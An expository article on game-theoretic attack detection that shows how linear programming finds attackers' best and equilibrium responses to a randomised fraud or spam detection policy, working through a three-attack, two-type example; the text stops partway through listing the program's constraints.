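# Computing an attacker's best response to a randomised detection policy by linear programming

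## The detection game and the problem to be solved

Attack detection means deciding whether behaviour such as an email, a card payment or a login comes from an attacker or an ordinary user. Attackers make this harder by adapting. A spammer who finds out which words trigger a filter stops using them, and a thief who knows that a bank checks every payment above 500 euros steals 499. Researchers therefore treat detection as a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of their main conclusions is that the defender should flag behaviour partly at random, with carefully chosen probabilities.

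Suppose a defender has fixed those probabilities. Attackers of several types, with different goals, each look for the attack that gives them the highest payoff. Finding it often takes only simple arithmetic. The problem is harder when several attacks tie for the highest payoff, because how attackers divide among the tied attacks determines whether the defender's probabilities are still the right ones. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, is used for this harder case.

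The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article uses a story to show why predictable choices fail. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second has falling rocks, and the third has cobras. A pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank and succeeds only by choosing the same bridge. Each can work out any reason the other has for preferring a particular bridge. Both should therefore choose at random, with probabilities that take the rocks and cobras into account.

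### The players and their payoffs

In the detection game of Roussillon and Loiseau's *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), a defender receives samples, each a description v of some behaviour, such as the counts of certain words in an email or the amount of a card payment. The set V of possible descriptions is finite. With probability p_a a sample comes from an attacker, who chooses v deliberately. Otherwise it is innocent, and v follows a probability distribution P_0, which is fixed because ordinary users do not react to the defender. P_0(v) is the share of innocent behaviour with description v.

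In this model, an attack is one option v available to the attacker. The same v may also appear in innocent traffic, so flagging it can cause false alarms.

Attackers come in m types. Each type i has its own payoffs, and the defender knows only the probability p_i that an attacker belongs to type i. The payoffs depend on who sent the sample and on what the defender did with it.

| Who sent v | Defender flags v | Defender lets v pass |
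|---|---|---|
| Attacker of type i | attacker pays U_i^d(v), defender gains U_i^d(v) | attacker gains U_i^u(v), defender loses U_i^u(v) |
| Ordinary user | defender pays C_fa(v), the cost of a false alarm | nobody gains or loses |

To illustrate the game with real data, Roussillon and Loiseau used 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assumed a single attacker type and set U^u(v) to the payment amount and U^d(v) to zero, so a thief who is caught gains nothing. They set the false-alarm cost to a fixed fraction of the amount. They meant this as a demonstration, not as a system a bank could deploy.

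A classifier is a rule that sorts every v into "flag" or "pass". Twenty possible descriptions already allow 2^20 classifiers, more than a million. A detection policy is the defender's rule for flagging, and a mixed policy draws that rule at random. The payoffs depend only on the detection probability π(v), which is the total chance of drawing a classifier that flags v, so both players can work with |V| probabilities instead of 2^|V| classifiers. The defender can achieve any list of such probabilities by drawing a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging v whenever π(v) ≥ t. A description with π(v) = 0.3 is then flagged in 30% of draws.

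A type-i attacker who chooses v can expect

(1 − π(v)) · U_i^u(v) − π(v) · U_i^d(v) = U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v),

where D_i(v) = U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v) is the detection loss: the difference, to this attacker, between escaping and getting caught. Roussillon and Loiseau allow arbitrary payoff functions, but their formulas divide by D_i(v) and hold only where it is positive, that is, where the attacker would rather escape.

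The defender loses what the attackers gain and pays for false alarms on top. After division by p_a, which changes nothing about which policy is best, the defender's expected payoff is

− Σ_i p_i · (expected payoff of type i) − Σ_v w(v) · π(v), with w(v) = ((1 − p_a)/p_a) · C_fa(v) · P_0(v).

The false-alarm weight w(v) is the expected cost of always flagging innocent behaviour v, relative to the rate of attacks.

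Apart from the false-alarm sum, which the attacker cannot affect, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The game is therefore very nearly zero-sum (zero-sum means that the players' payoffs always add up to zero), and much of the theory depends on this.

Both players know every quantity in the game except the attacker's type, which only the attacker knows. This is a strong assumption because a defender generally does not know the attacker's payoffs exactly, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues acknowledge in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. They suggest types as one way to model this uncertainty.

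### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

A best response is a choice, possibly random, that maximises a player's expected payoff against a fixed strategy of the other player. For example, an attacker might have two options. The first has U^u = 3 and D = 4, and the defender flags it half the time, so its expected payoff is 3 − 0.5 · 4 = 1. The second has a payoff of 2 and is never flagged, so it is the best response. If the defender flagged the first option only a quarter of the time, both options would have an expected payoff of 2, and either one, or any random mixture of the two, would be a best response.

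In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the defender has a policy and each attacker type has a response such that nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. This stability is the "Nash" part, and "Bayes" refers to the private types, which the other player knows only as probabilities. John Harsanyi introduced such games into game theory in 1967 and 1968. Most detection games have no equilibrium without randomness. If the defender always used the same classifier, attackers would switch to whatever it lets through, and the defender would then want a different classifier.

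Equilibrium suits a situation in which both sides move at once, but the attacker can often observe the defender's policy first. A Stackelberg strategy is the best policy for the defender to commit to in that case, and committing can raise the defender's payoff substantially. Korzhyk and colleagues give a two-by-two game in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

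| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player always does better with a than with b. The column player knows this and answers with c, so the row player gets 1. Suppose instead that the row player openly commits to playing a and b with probability one half each. The column player then gets 0.5 on average from either column. By the usual convention, ties are broken in the row player's favour, so the column player picks d and the row player gets 2.5 on average. The convention matters little here, because the row player could make d strictly better for the column player by playing b slightly more often, which would barely reduce the row player's own payoff.

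*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who observes the actual configuration of the detectors from one who knows the mixed strategy but not which configuration was drawn. A Stackelberg strategy that relies on randomness works only against the second kind of attacker, who must choose an attack from the probabilities alone.

The choice between the two ideas matters less in the detection game than the two-by-two example suggests. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender's strategy in any Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a min-max policy, which maximises the defender's payoff against the worst responses to it. A Stackelberg strategy has the same property, so the defender can use the same policy whether or not attackers observe it.

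Against an open commitment, the attackers can play any best response. In an equilibrium, the choices of all the types taken together must also leave the defender with no reason to change the policy. Not every best response of all types meets this extra condition, and one that does is called an equilibrium response.

### From air marshals to fraud filters

The model builds on work on guarding physical targets. In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) wanted to place armed air marshals on American airliners, which then made about 27,000 domestic and over 2,000 international flights a day. In their security game, the defender spreads a limited number of guards over a list of targets, and the attacker watches and then picks one target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is attacked while guarded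 and one for each side if it is attacked while unguarded.

Earlier methods listed every possible assignment of guards. There were roughly 800 assignments for dog units at the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, but there are 1.7 × 10^13 for 10 guards and 100 targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues replaced the assignments with one coverage probability per target, the forerunner of π(v) in the detection game. Korzhyk and colleagues report that a scheduling program based on Stackelberg games went into service at the airport in 2007, and that the Federal Air Marshals use a similar one. Some of these systems also had to account for uncertainty about the type of adversary, as Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe in *Game Theory for Security* (2012).

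In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016; journal version 2017), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio studied a detection problem in which the defender is constrained by false alarms rather than a shortage of guards. Their attacker has a single type, collects a reward R(v) whether or not the defender catches the attack, and pays a fixed cost c_d if detected. This description fits the maker of a malicious app, because the app earns money before the store removes it, but, as they acknowledge, it does not fit a spammer, because nobody reads the mail that a filter has caught. In the notation above, their assumption makes the detection loss D(v) equal to c_d for every attack. Under this assumption, they showed that the defender loses nothing by using only classifiers that flag everything above some level of reward, of which there are only |V| + 1. They also warned that two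 or more types of strategic attacker would change the game significantly.

Roussillon and Loiseau let the detection loss vary from attack to attack, which alone makes the earlier solution method fail, and they allowed any number of types. As before, the defender has no fixed budget and can flag as much as they like, limited only by the penalty for false alarms. This avoids the awkward problem of assigning guards to targets.

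Newer work still uses typed attackers. In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), the defender operates a virtual power plant, a group of small energy sources run together as one station. The operator holds beliefs about the attacker's type, updates them as detections come in, and expects each type to choose its best response to the detection strategy.

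### What the attacker's response is for

It is usually the defender who wants to know the attacker's best response. A bank, for example, may have built its policy by trial and error and need to know its worst-case payoff. Let G_i be the highest expected payoff that type i can obtain against the policy. The defender's worst-case payoff is then − Σ_i p_i · G_i − Σ_v w(v) · π(v). Ties don't matter here, since every attack that reaches G_i gives the same worst-case payoff.

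To check a claimed equilibrium, researchers compute each side's best response to the other's strategy and see whether it gives a higher payoff than that side's current strategy. Numerical methods seldom reduce the difference to exactly zero, so *CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for cybersecurity, uses an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

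Computing the attacker's best response can also be a step in computing the policy itself. In *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, Li and Vorobeychik (2015) had a linear program too large to solve whole, and they dealt with this partly by constraint generation. In general, this method involves solving the program for only a few attacks, computing the attacker's best response to the resulting policy, adding that attack to the program, and repeating until no new attack does better. Each round requires a best response, so the speed of computing it matters.

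### Linear programs, duals and running time

A linear program is a problem of choosing numbers to maximise or minimise a weighted sum of them while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. For example, a customs inspector has 4 hours to search containers and parcels. An hour on containers turns up 3 illegal goods on average and an hour on parcels turns up 2, but the container scanner is free for only 3 hours. With x hours on containers and y on parcels, the inspector wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, which turns up 11 illegal goods on average.

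Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each limit in the original. Each variable measures how much a little more of the limited resource would be worth. In the example, one more hour of working time would bring 2 more finds and one more hour of scanner time would bring 1, so the dual variables are 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the inspector's 4 hours and the scanner's 3 hours gives 4 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 11, the same number as before. The two results always agree when a linear program has a best solution, and this agreement proves that no better plan exists.

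In the detection game, a response of type i is a list of probabilities α_v^i, one for each attack v, that add up to 1. The linear program that finds an equilibrium response has nothing to maximise, so any probabilities that satisfy all its constraints are a solution.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length 60, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 3,600 of them, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^18, or more than 36 years at a billion steps a second. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, states that the length of the input includes both the number of variables and the space needed to write down the figures. If an algorithm runs in strongly polynomial time, the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a fixed power of the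 number of variables and constraints, however long the figures are.

A running time polynomial in |V| is useful only if someone can list V, and k yes-or-no features already produce 2^k descriptions. Small changes to the game can also affect how hard it is to solve. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) poses the still unresolved question of whether a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a security game with many attacker types and a limited number of guards can always be found in polynomial time.

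### A game with three attacks and two types

The later calculations use a small example with three attacks, a, b and c, which might stand for small, medium and large card payments. One sample in five is an attack (p_a = 0.2), and every false alarm costs C_fa = 5. The two attacker types are equally likely (p_1 = p_2 = 0.5). The first type gains more from larger payments. The second gains most from medium ones, perhaps because the goods are easier to resell.

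| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of innocent behaviour, P_0(v) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| False-alarm weight, w(v) | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Type 1's gain if it escapes, U_1^u(v) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Type 2's gain if it escapes, U_2^u(v) | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Either type's cost upon detection, U_i^d(v) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Type 1's detection loss, D_1(v) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Type 2's detection loss, D_2(v) | 4 | 10 | 6 |

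The weights follow from the other figures. Out of 100 samples, 20 are attacks and 80 are innocent, of which 56 look like *a*. A defender who flagged every sample that looks like *a* would incur a false-alarm loss of 56 · 5 = 280, or 14 per attack.

Type 1 expects a payoff of 2 − 4π(a) from attack a, 6 − 8π(b) from b and 10 − 12π(c) from c, where π(x) is the probability that attack x is detected. Type 2 expects 2 − 4π(a), 8 − 10π(b) and 4 − 6π(c) respectively from the same attacks.

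## Computing each type's best response to a fixed policy

Predicting how attackers will respond to a fixed policy takes three calculations: how often the policy flags each attack, each type's expected payoff from each attack, and which attacks give each type its highest expected payoff.

### One number per attack

The detection probabilities π(v) are enough to calculate every payoff because an attacker's result depends on whether the defender flags v, not on which rule the defender drew. If the defender draws each rule k with probability β_k, a type-i attacker who chooses v can expect

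U_i^u(v) · (sum of β_k over rules that pass v) − U_i^d(v) · (sum of β_k over rules that flag v).

The two sums are 1 − π(v) and π(v), so the formula depends on the individual rules only through π(v). The cost of false alarms simplifies in the same way, because an innocent sample v costs C_fa(v) under every rule that flags it. Xu does the same calculation for guards and targets, using the probability that a guard covers the target in place of π(v).

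Two policies with the same detection probabilities therefore give everyone the same expected payoffs, even if their rules differ. In the example with attacks a, b and c, suppose the defender never flags a, flags b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 2/3. At least three policies have these probabilities. The table shows how often each rule comes up, on average, in 15 draws.

| The rule flags | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
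|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| b only | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| c only | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| nothing | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Each policy flags b in 9 of 15 draws and c in 10 of 15, so an attacker who makes one payment is indifferent between the policies. The policies would differ for an attacker who made payments b and c under the same draw. Similarly, *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* shows that detection probabilities alone are not enough information when an intruder must pass several sensors.

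Working with π rather than the rules matters most in large games. Roussillon and Loiseau tested their method on an artificial bank-fraud game with one attack for every whole number of euros from 0 to 25,691. The number of possible rules in that game has more than 7,700 digits, while π is a list of 25,692 numbers.

### Turning the numbers back into a policy

The random threshold t described earlier, which flags every v with π(v) ≥ t, turns the list π back into a working policy.

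In the example, π = (0, 0.6, 2/3), and the result depends on where t falls:

- If t is at most 0.6, the defender flags b and c. This has probability 0.6.
- If t is above 0.6 but at most 2/3, the defender flags only c. This has probability 2/3 − 0.6 = 1/15.
- If t is above 2/3, the defender flags nothing. This has probability 1/3.

This is Policy 1 in the table. The defender would flag a only if t were exactly 0, which has probability zero.

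Dritsoula and colleagues construct the same mixture without a random threshold. They sort the attacks by detection probability, from lowest to highest. The rule that flags everything gets the lowest probability as its weight. The rule that flags everything except the first attack gets the second-lowest probability minus the lowest, and so on up the list. The rule that flags nothing gets the remaining weight. In the example, the weights are 0, 0.6, 1/15 and 1/3. The construction uses at most |V| + 1 rules, and each rule flags a subset of what the previous one flags.

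Recovering a policy is this easy because the defender may use any rule. Defenders with guards have less freedom. In an example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, one guard protects three targets but can follow only two schedules, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other covering targets 2 and 3. No policy can cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and never cover target 2, because both schedules include target 2. In general, as Xu explains, the achievable lists of probabilities are the weighted averages of the allowed assignments. These limits matter when designing a policy, but they do not affect the attackers' response to an existing one, since any policy the defender can carry out has a definite π.

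### Each type's highest payoff

Write r_i(v) for the payoff that type i can expect from attack v under the fixed policy:

r_i(v) = U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v).

The highest of these values is G_i, and the attacks that reach it are the type's most-rewarding attacks.

| | a | b | c | G_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, π(v) | 0 | 0.6 | 2/3 | |
| Type 1's expected payoff, r_1(v) | 2 − 4 · 0 = 2 | 6 − 8 · 0.6 = 1.2 | 10 − 12 · 2/3 = 2 | 2 |
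| Type 2's expected payoff, r_2(v) | 2 − 4 · 0 = 2 | 8 − 10 · 0.6 = 2 | 4 − 6 · 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

Type 1 does equally well with a and c, and type 2 does equally well with a and b. Before the defender acts, c is worth five times as much as a to type 1, but the high chance of detection removes that advantage.

An attacker may also choose at random, but this never brings it more than G_i, because its expected payoff is a weighted average of the values r_i(v) and cannot exceed the largest of them. The expected payoff equals G_i only if all the probability is on most-rewarding attacks. Type 1 gets 2 from any mix of a and c, but a 10% chance of choosing b would lower its payoff to 1.92.

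The calculation treats each type separately because no type's choice affects another's payoff. Roussillon and Loiseau define equilibrium using the average payoff over all types, but they note that this is equivalent to each type maximising its own payoff. Computing the responses to a fixed policy therefore takes m · |V| payoffs, or 1,000 for 100 attacks and 10 types. A standard alternative, the Harsanyi transformation, merges all the types into a single attacker who chooses a plan such as "a if I am type 1, b if I am type 2". There are |V|^m such plans, which means 9 in the example but 10^20 for 100 attacks and 10 types. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, prove that a defender looking for the best policy to commit to can also work with the separate types without loss.

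The scan has to check every attack because the payoffs need not follow any pattern. In Roussillon and Loiseau's first test game, attacks are numbered 0 to 100. For one of the two types, the attacker gains r if attack r escapes detection and loses 30 times the last digit of r if it is detected. If the defender flagged attacks 59 and 60 with probability 0.2 each, the expected payoff would be 59 − 0.2 · 329 = −6.8 for attack 59 and 60 − 0.2 · 60 = 48 for attack 60. Someone who checked only every tenth attack, or stopped when payoffs began to fall, could miss the best one.

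Comparing expected payoffs also assumes that attackers are indifferent to risk. In the example, type 1 gains 2 for certain from a. From c it gains 10 with probability 1/3 and loses 2 with probability 2/3, which also averages 2. A cautious attacker would prefer a. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, cite research suggesting that terrorist groups are risk-averse, and they model this by converting payoffs to a different scale before averaging them. For example, if type 1 counted every loss double, c would be worth 10/3 − 8/3 = 2/3 and a would still be worth 2. The scan works the same way on the converted payoffs, but a and c no longer tie. The rest of the example assumes that attackers care only about the average payoff.

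### The same calculation as a linear program

The best response is also the solution of a linear program. Let α_v^i be the probability that type i chooses attack v. The type wants to

maximise Σ_v α_v^i · r_i(v), subject to Σ_v α_v^i = 1 and α_v^i ≥ 0 for every v.

The policy is fixed, so every r_i(v) is a known number and only the probabilities are unknown. For type 1, the program maximises 2α_a + 1.2α_b + 2α_c. The maximum is 2, attained whenever α_b = 0.

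Apart from the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative, the program has a single constraint, so its dual has a single variable, G_i. The dual is to

minimise G_i, subject to G_i ≥ r_i(v) for every v.

The solution to the dual is the smallest number that is at least as large as every payoff on the list, which is the highest payoff. In the customs example, the dual variables gave the value of an extra hour of working time or scanner time. Here the limited resource is the total probability of 1, and G_i is the value to the attacker of one more attack under the same policy.

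A short calculation shows how the two programs fit together. Take any response α and any number G_i that meets the dual's constraints. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

G_i − Σ_v α_v^i · r_i(v) = Σ_v α_v^i · (G_i − r_i(v)).

No term on the right can be negative, so no response can earn more than G_i. If the response earns exactly G_i, the left side is zero, and every term on the right must then be zero as well:

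α_v^i · (G_i − r_i(v)) = 0 for every v.

This condition, called complementary slackness, means that an attack has probability zero unless it has the highest payoff. For type 1, the payoff of b is 0.8 below the maximum, so α_b must be 0. Attacks a and c both have the maximum payoff, so the condition does not determine their probabilities.

The follower, the player who responds to the fixed policy, can find a best response without a linear program by comparing the payoffs of the available options. Paruchuri and colleagues call it straightforward that the follower does best by putting all the probability on an option with the highest payoff. They still write down a linear program and its dual, because they use the dual and complementary slackness to describe a best response by conditions that they can build into a larger optimisation problem.

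Such conditions are already useful when the policy is fixed. Suppose an investigator finds that 50% of past attacks were a, 20% were b and 30% were c, and wants to know whether both types could have been playing best responses. The scan shows that type 1 uses only a and c and type 2 only a and b, but not how often each type uses them. Since the types are equally likely, the investigator can add three linear conditions:

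- 0.5α_a^1 + 0.5α_a^2 = 0.5
- 0.5α_b^1 + 0.5α_b^2 = 0.2
- 0.5α_c^1 + 0.5α_c^2 = 0.3

Only type 1 uses c, so it must choose c 60% of the time and a 40% of the time. Only type 2 uses b, so it must choose b 40% of the time and a 60% of the time. These figures also give the right share for a, so the records are consistent with best responses. They would be inconsistent if 60% of past attacks had been c, because type 1 makes up only half of the attackers. With three attacks, this is easy to work out by hand. With hundreds of attacks and several types, the conditions overlap and cannot be checked by scanning each type separately, but a linear program can check them all together.

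### Four ways to require a best response

Such a program needs constraints that restrict each type to its most rewarding attacks. The table lists four ways to write them. All four are usable when π is known, but they differ much more when π is one of the unknowns, as it is for a defender still looking for a policy.

| Method | Condition for type i | When π is known | When π is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
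| Zero probabilities | α_v^i = 0 wherever r_i(v) < G_i | Linear | Depends on the solution |
| Equal payoff | Σ_v α_v^i · r_i(v) = G_i | Linear | Multiplies unknowns together |
| Binary variables | 0 ≤ G_i − r_i(v) ≤ (1 − q_v^i) · M, with each q_v^i either 0 or 1 | Linear except for the 0-or-1 variables | Linear except for the 0-or-1 variables |
| One program per attack | r_i(v*) ≥ r_i(v) for a chosen attack v* and every v | A list of comparisons | Linear, but needs many programs |

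Roussillon and Loiseau set the other probabilities to zero. One scan of the list of attacks gives G_i, and a second removes every attack whose payoff is below G_i. In the example, this eliminates α_b^1 and α_c^2, which reduces the program from six variables to four.

The method fails when π is unknown, because nobody can tell in advance which attacks will have the highest payoff. For small games, *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* describes guessing which options each player uses, setting all other probabilities to zero, and requiring the chosen options to have equal payoffs and the others to have no higher payoff. If the guess is wrong, these conditions have no solution and one tries another. The number of possible guesses grows exponentially, from 7 non-empty subsets for three attacks to more than a million for 20.

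The equal-payoff condition needs only one equation per type, because a weighted average can equal the largest of its values only if all the weight is on values of that size. For type 1 the equation is 2α_a + 1.2α_b + 2α_c = 2, which forces α_b = 0 because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation also makes the preliminary scan unnecessary. The program can treat G_i as an unknown and include the dual's constraints G_i ≥ r_i(v). Together with the equation, these constraints force G_i to equal the highest payoff.

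Rounding affects the two methods differently. If someone enters π(c) as 0.667 instead of 2/3, type 1's payoff from c becomes 1.996. A strict comparison with 2 would then remove c from the list, although c ties with a in the exact calculation. An equal-payoff condition that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 would keep c, but it would also let type 1 choose b with a probability of up to about 1%.

When π is unknown, the equation for type 1 contains terms such as 12 · α_c · π(c), which multiply two unknowns. Linear programming requires that a point halfway between two solutions of the constraints also be a solution, and this can fail when the constraints contain such products. For example, α = 0 with π = 1 and α = 1 with π = 0 both satisfy α · π = 0, but the halfway point has α · π = 1/4.

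Paruchuri and colleagues avoid this kind of product with binary variables. For each type, exactly one q_v^i equals 1, marking the attack that the type chooses. The condition for that attack becomes 0 ≤ G_i − r_i(v) ≤ 0, so its payoff must equal G_i. For every other attack, the upper limit is M, a constant large enough to have no effect, and the lower limit ensures that the payoff does not exceed G_i. Since r_i(v) changes in proportion to π(v), the constraints remain linear even when the policy is unknown. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take far longer to solve than ordinary linear ones.

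The constant M must be at least as large as any gap between G_i and r_i(v) that can occur. In the example, the payoffs of both types lie between −2 and 10 under every possible policy, so M = 12 is enough. With M = 0.5 and the fixed policy above, the constraints for type 1 would have no solution, because the payoff of b is 0.8 below the maximum. If the policy were unknown, too small an M would be more dangerous, because it would exclude some policies without warning, possibly including the best one. A very large M is also a problem, because solvers accept values that are only nearly whole. If a solver treats 0.999999 as 1 and M is 10 million, the attack it marks as the best could have a payoff 10 below the maximum.

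Marking a single attack is enough for a defender who wants to know what the attackers can gain, since every attack in an optimal mixture is itself optimal. It is not enough for the investigator, who needs type 1 to divide its attacks between a and c to match the records. In one of their programs, Kiekintveld and colleagues use binary variables to mark the whole set of tied targets and allow guards only at targets in that set. The investigator could similarly let any number of the q_v^i equal 1 and require α_v^i ≤ q_v^i, so that a type can choose only marked attacks but can mix them freely.

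Fixing the policy also fixes the set of best attacks, so the binary variables are unnecessary. Qian and colleagues use this in their work on cautious attackers. Their first program treated the policy as unknown and contained both binary variables and products of unknowns. A powerful commercial solver took about 1 minute for two targets and about 15 minutes for three, and it found only locally optimal solutions, which no small change can improve. Their later algorithm fixes the coverage probabilities and solves a series of linear problems, coming as close to the true optimum as the user wishes.

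The remaining method picks a candidate attack v* and requires its payoff to be at least as high as that of every other attack. When π is known, each comparison is either true or false. For type 1, a and c pass and b fails, as in the scan. When π is unknown, the comparisons become linear constraints on the policy. The standard way to find the best policy to commit to against a single type of opponent is to solve one linear program for each candidate. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, shows how to merge these into one linear program. With several types, each program needs a candidate for every type, so there can be up to |V|^m programs.

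For the fixed policy in the example, setting probabilities to zero is the simplest choice. Type 1 then makes a share x of its attacks on c and the rest on a, while type 2 makes a share y of its attacks on b and the rest on a. Both types play best responses for any x and y between 0 and 1.

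## Choosing among equally good attacks so that the policy stays optimal

In the example, type 1 can devote any share x of its attacks to c, and type 2 any share y to b, and both still get their highest payoff of 2. But for almost all values of x and y, the defender could do better by changing the policy, and the attackers would then want to change their attacks too.

### How a best response can upset the policy

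Suppose type 1 always plays c. Out of 100 samples, 20 are attacks, and 10 of those are now c. The defender gains 12 by catching one of these 10 instead of missing it, so flagging c every time rather than never gains 10 · 12 = 120, or 6 for each of the 20 attacks. The false alarms lose the defender only 2 per attack, the weight w(c). The defender should therefore flag c every time instead of two times out of three.

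Type 1 would then lose 2 each time it used c, so it would switch to a, which still gives it 2. Once nobody used c, flagging it would produce only false alarms, so the defender would stop flagging it. Type 1 could then return to c and gain 10 each time.

The cycle cannot start if type 1 uses c just often enough that the gain from always flagging c equals the loss. The gain is 6x per attack and the loss is 2, so x must be 1/3. For b, the gain is 0.5 · 10 · y = 5y and the loss is 4, so y must be 0.8.

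The investigator's records from the earlier example (50% a, 20% b and 30% c) fit best responses with x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, but not an equilibrium. Flagging c would gain 3.6 per attack at a cost of 2, and flagging b would gain 2 at a cost of 4, so a defender who expected the same attacks to continue should always flag c and never flag b.

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same difficulty in a game about movement. The attacker travels through a network towards one of two possible goals, and at every step the defender must assign resources to one goal or the other without knowing which is real. The paper starts from a simple defender strategy that favours the likelier goal whenever the attacker makes new progress towards it. Against this strategy, an attacker who really wants that goal does equally well on many routes. If the goal is 3.5 units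 away, the attacker meets 3.5 units of defence on average, even after a detour. But the defender may be able to exploit an attacker who picks just one of these routes, so Rostobaya and colleagues choose a mixture of routes that keeps the defender's original strategy optimal.

Type 1 gains nothing by playing c a third of the time rather than half the time, so attackers have no obvious reason to mix in exactly the right proportions. Dritsoula and colleagues mention two usual explanations. One is that a mixed strategy can describe a population, in which a third of type-1 attackers always use c and the rest always use a. The other is that players may learn from how often their opponents take each action, without calculating an equilibrium. If too many attackers moved to c, the defender would flag it more often and c would become less attractive. The equilibrium conditions do not guarantee that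 this adjustment converges.

Ties raise a different problem in Stackelberg models. In his lecture notes, Kroer distinguishes a strong equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a weak one, in which the follower breaks them against the leader. Only a strong equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. The distinction does not matter in the detection game, because ties leave the defender's payoff unchanged. In the example, that payoff is −2 − 4 · 0.6 − 2 · 2/3 ≈ −5.73 for every x and y. The attackers' choice among tied attacks affects only the payoff the defender could get by switching to another policy.

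### The balance conditions

The comparison of gain and cost works for any number of attacks and types. If the attackers' responses are fixed, the defender's expected payoff is

− Σ_i p_i · Σ_v α_v^i · (U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v)) − Σ_v w(v) · π(v).

Each detection probability π(v) appears in two places: once multiplied by the detection losses of the attackers who use v, and once multiplied by the false-alarm weight. The derivative of the payoff with respect to π(v) is therefore

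Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) − w(v).

The sum is the gain from detecting v, averaged over the types, and w(v) is the cost. The derivative does not contain π(v), so the payoff is linear in π(v). The defender should always flag v if the derivative is positive and never flag it if the derivative is negative. The defender is willing to flag v some of the time only if the derivative is zero.

For the defender to be content with a given policy, the attackers must therefore meet one condition for each attack:

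| Under the policy, the defender flags v | Required of the attackers |
|---|---|
| sometimes, 0 < π(v) < 1 | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) = w(v) |
| never, π(v) = 0 | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) ≤ w(v) |
| always, π(v) = 1 | Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) ≥ w(v) |

Roussillon and Loiseau prove in Lemma C.1 that these balance conditions hold in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Conversely, a policy that meets all of them is a best response to the attackers, because the defender's payoff is a sum of linear terms, one for each attack, and the defender can choose each π(v) independently. A defender with a limited number of guards could not do this, because protecting one target more would mean protecting another less.

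The conditions that restrict the attackers' probabilities come from the defender's payoff, whereas the attackers' payoffs determine the policy's detection probabilities. In the example, π(c) = 2/3 makes type 1 indifferent between a and c, and x = 1/3 makes the defender indifferent about flagging c.

### The linear program

An equilibrium response must satisfy the balance conditions and give every type its highest payoff. Roussillon and Loiseau combine the two requirements in a linear program, in their Proposition 3. The policy π is given, and a scan of the attacks supplies each G_i. The unknowns are the probabilities α_v^i. The program is to maximise 0, subject to:

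1. 0 ≤ α_v^i ≤ 1 for every type i and attack v.
2. Σ_v α_v^i = 1 for every type i.
3. α_v^i = 0 wherever U_i^u(v) − π(v) · D_i(v) < G_i.
4. Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) = w(v) for every v with 0 < π(v) < 1.
5. Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) ≤ w(v) for every v with π(v) = 0.
6. Σ_i p_i · α_v^i · D_i(v) ≥ w(v) for every v with π(v) = 1.

Lines 1 and 2 make each response a list of probabilities. Line 3 restricts each type to its most rewarding attacks, and lines 4 to 6 are the balance conditions. The objective is constant because any point that satisfies every line is a solution.

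The conditions in lines 4 to 6 link the types, because two types that both use an attack contribute to the same sum. With line 3 alone, each type could choose separately, as in the scan.

In the example, π = (0, 0.6, 2/3) and both types have a highest payoff of 2. Line 3 sets α_b^1 and α_c^2 to zero. The remaining lines are:

- α_a^1 + α_c^1 = 1 and α_a^2 + α_b^2 = 1, from line 2
- 0.5 · 10 · α_b^2 = 4, from line 4 for b
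- 0.5 · 12 · α_c^1 = 2, from line 4 for c
- 0.5 · 4 · α_a^1 + 0.5 · 4 · α_a^2 ≤ 14, from line 5 for a

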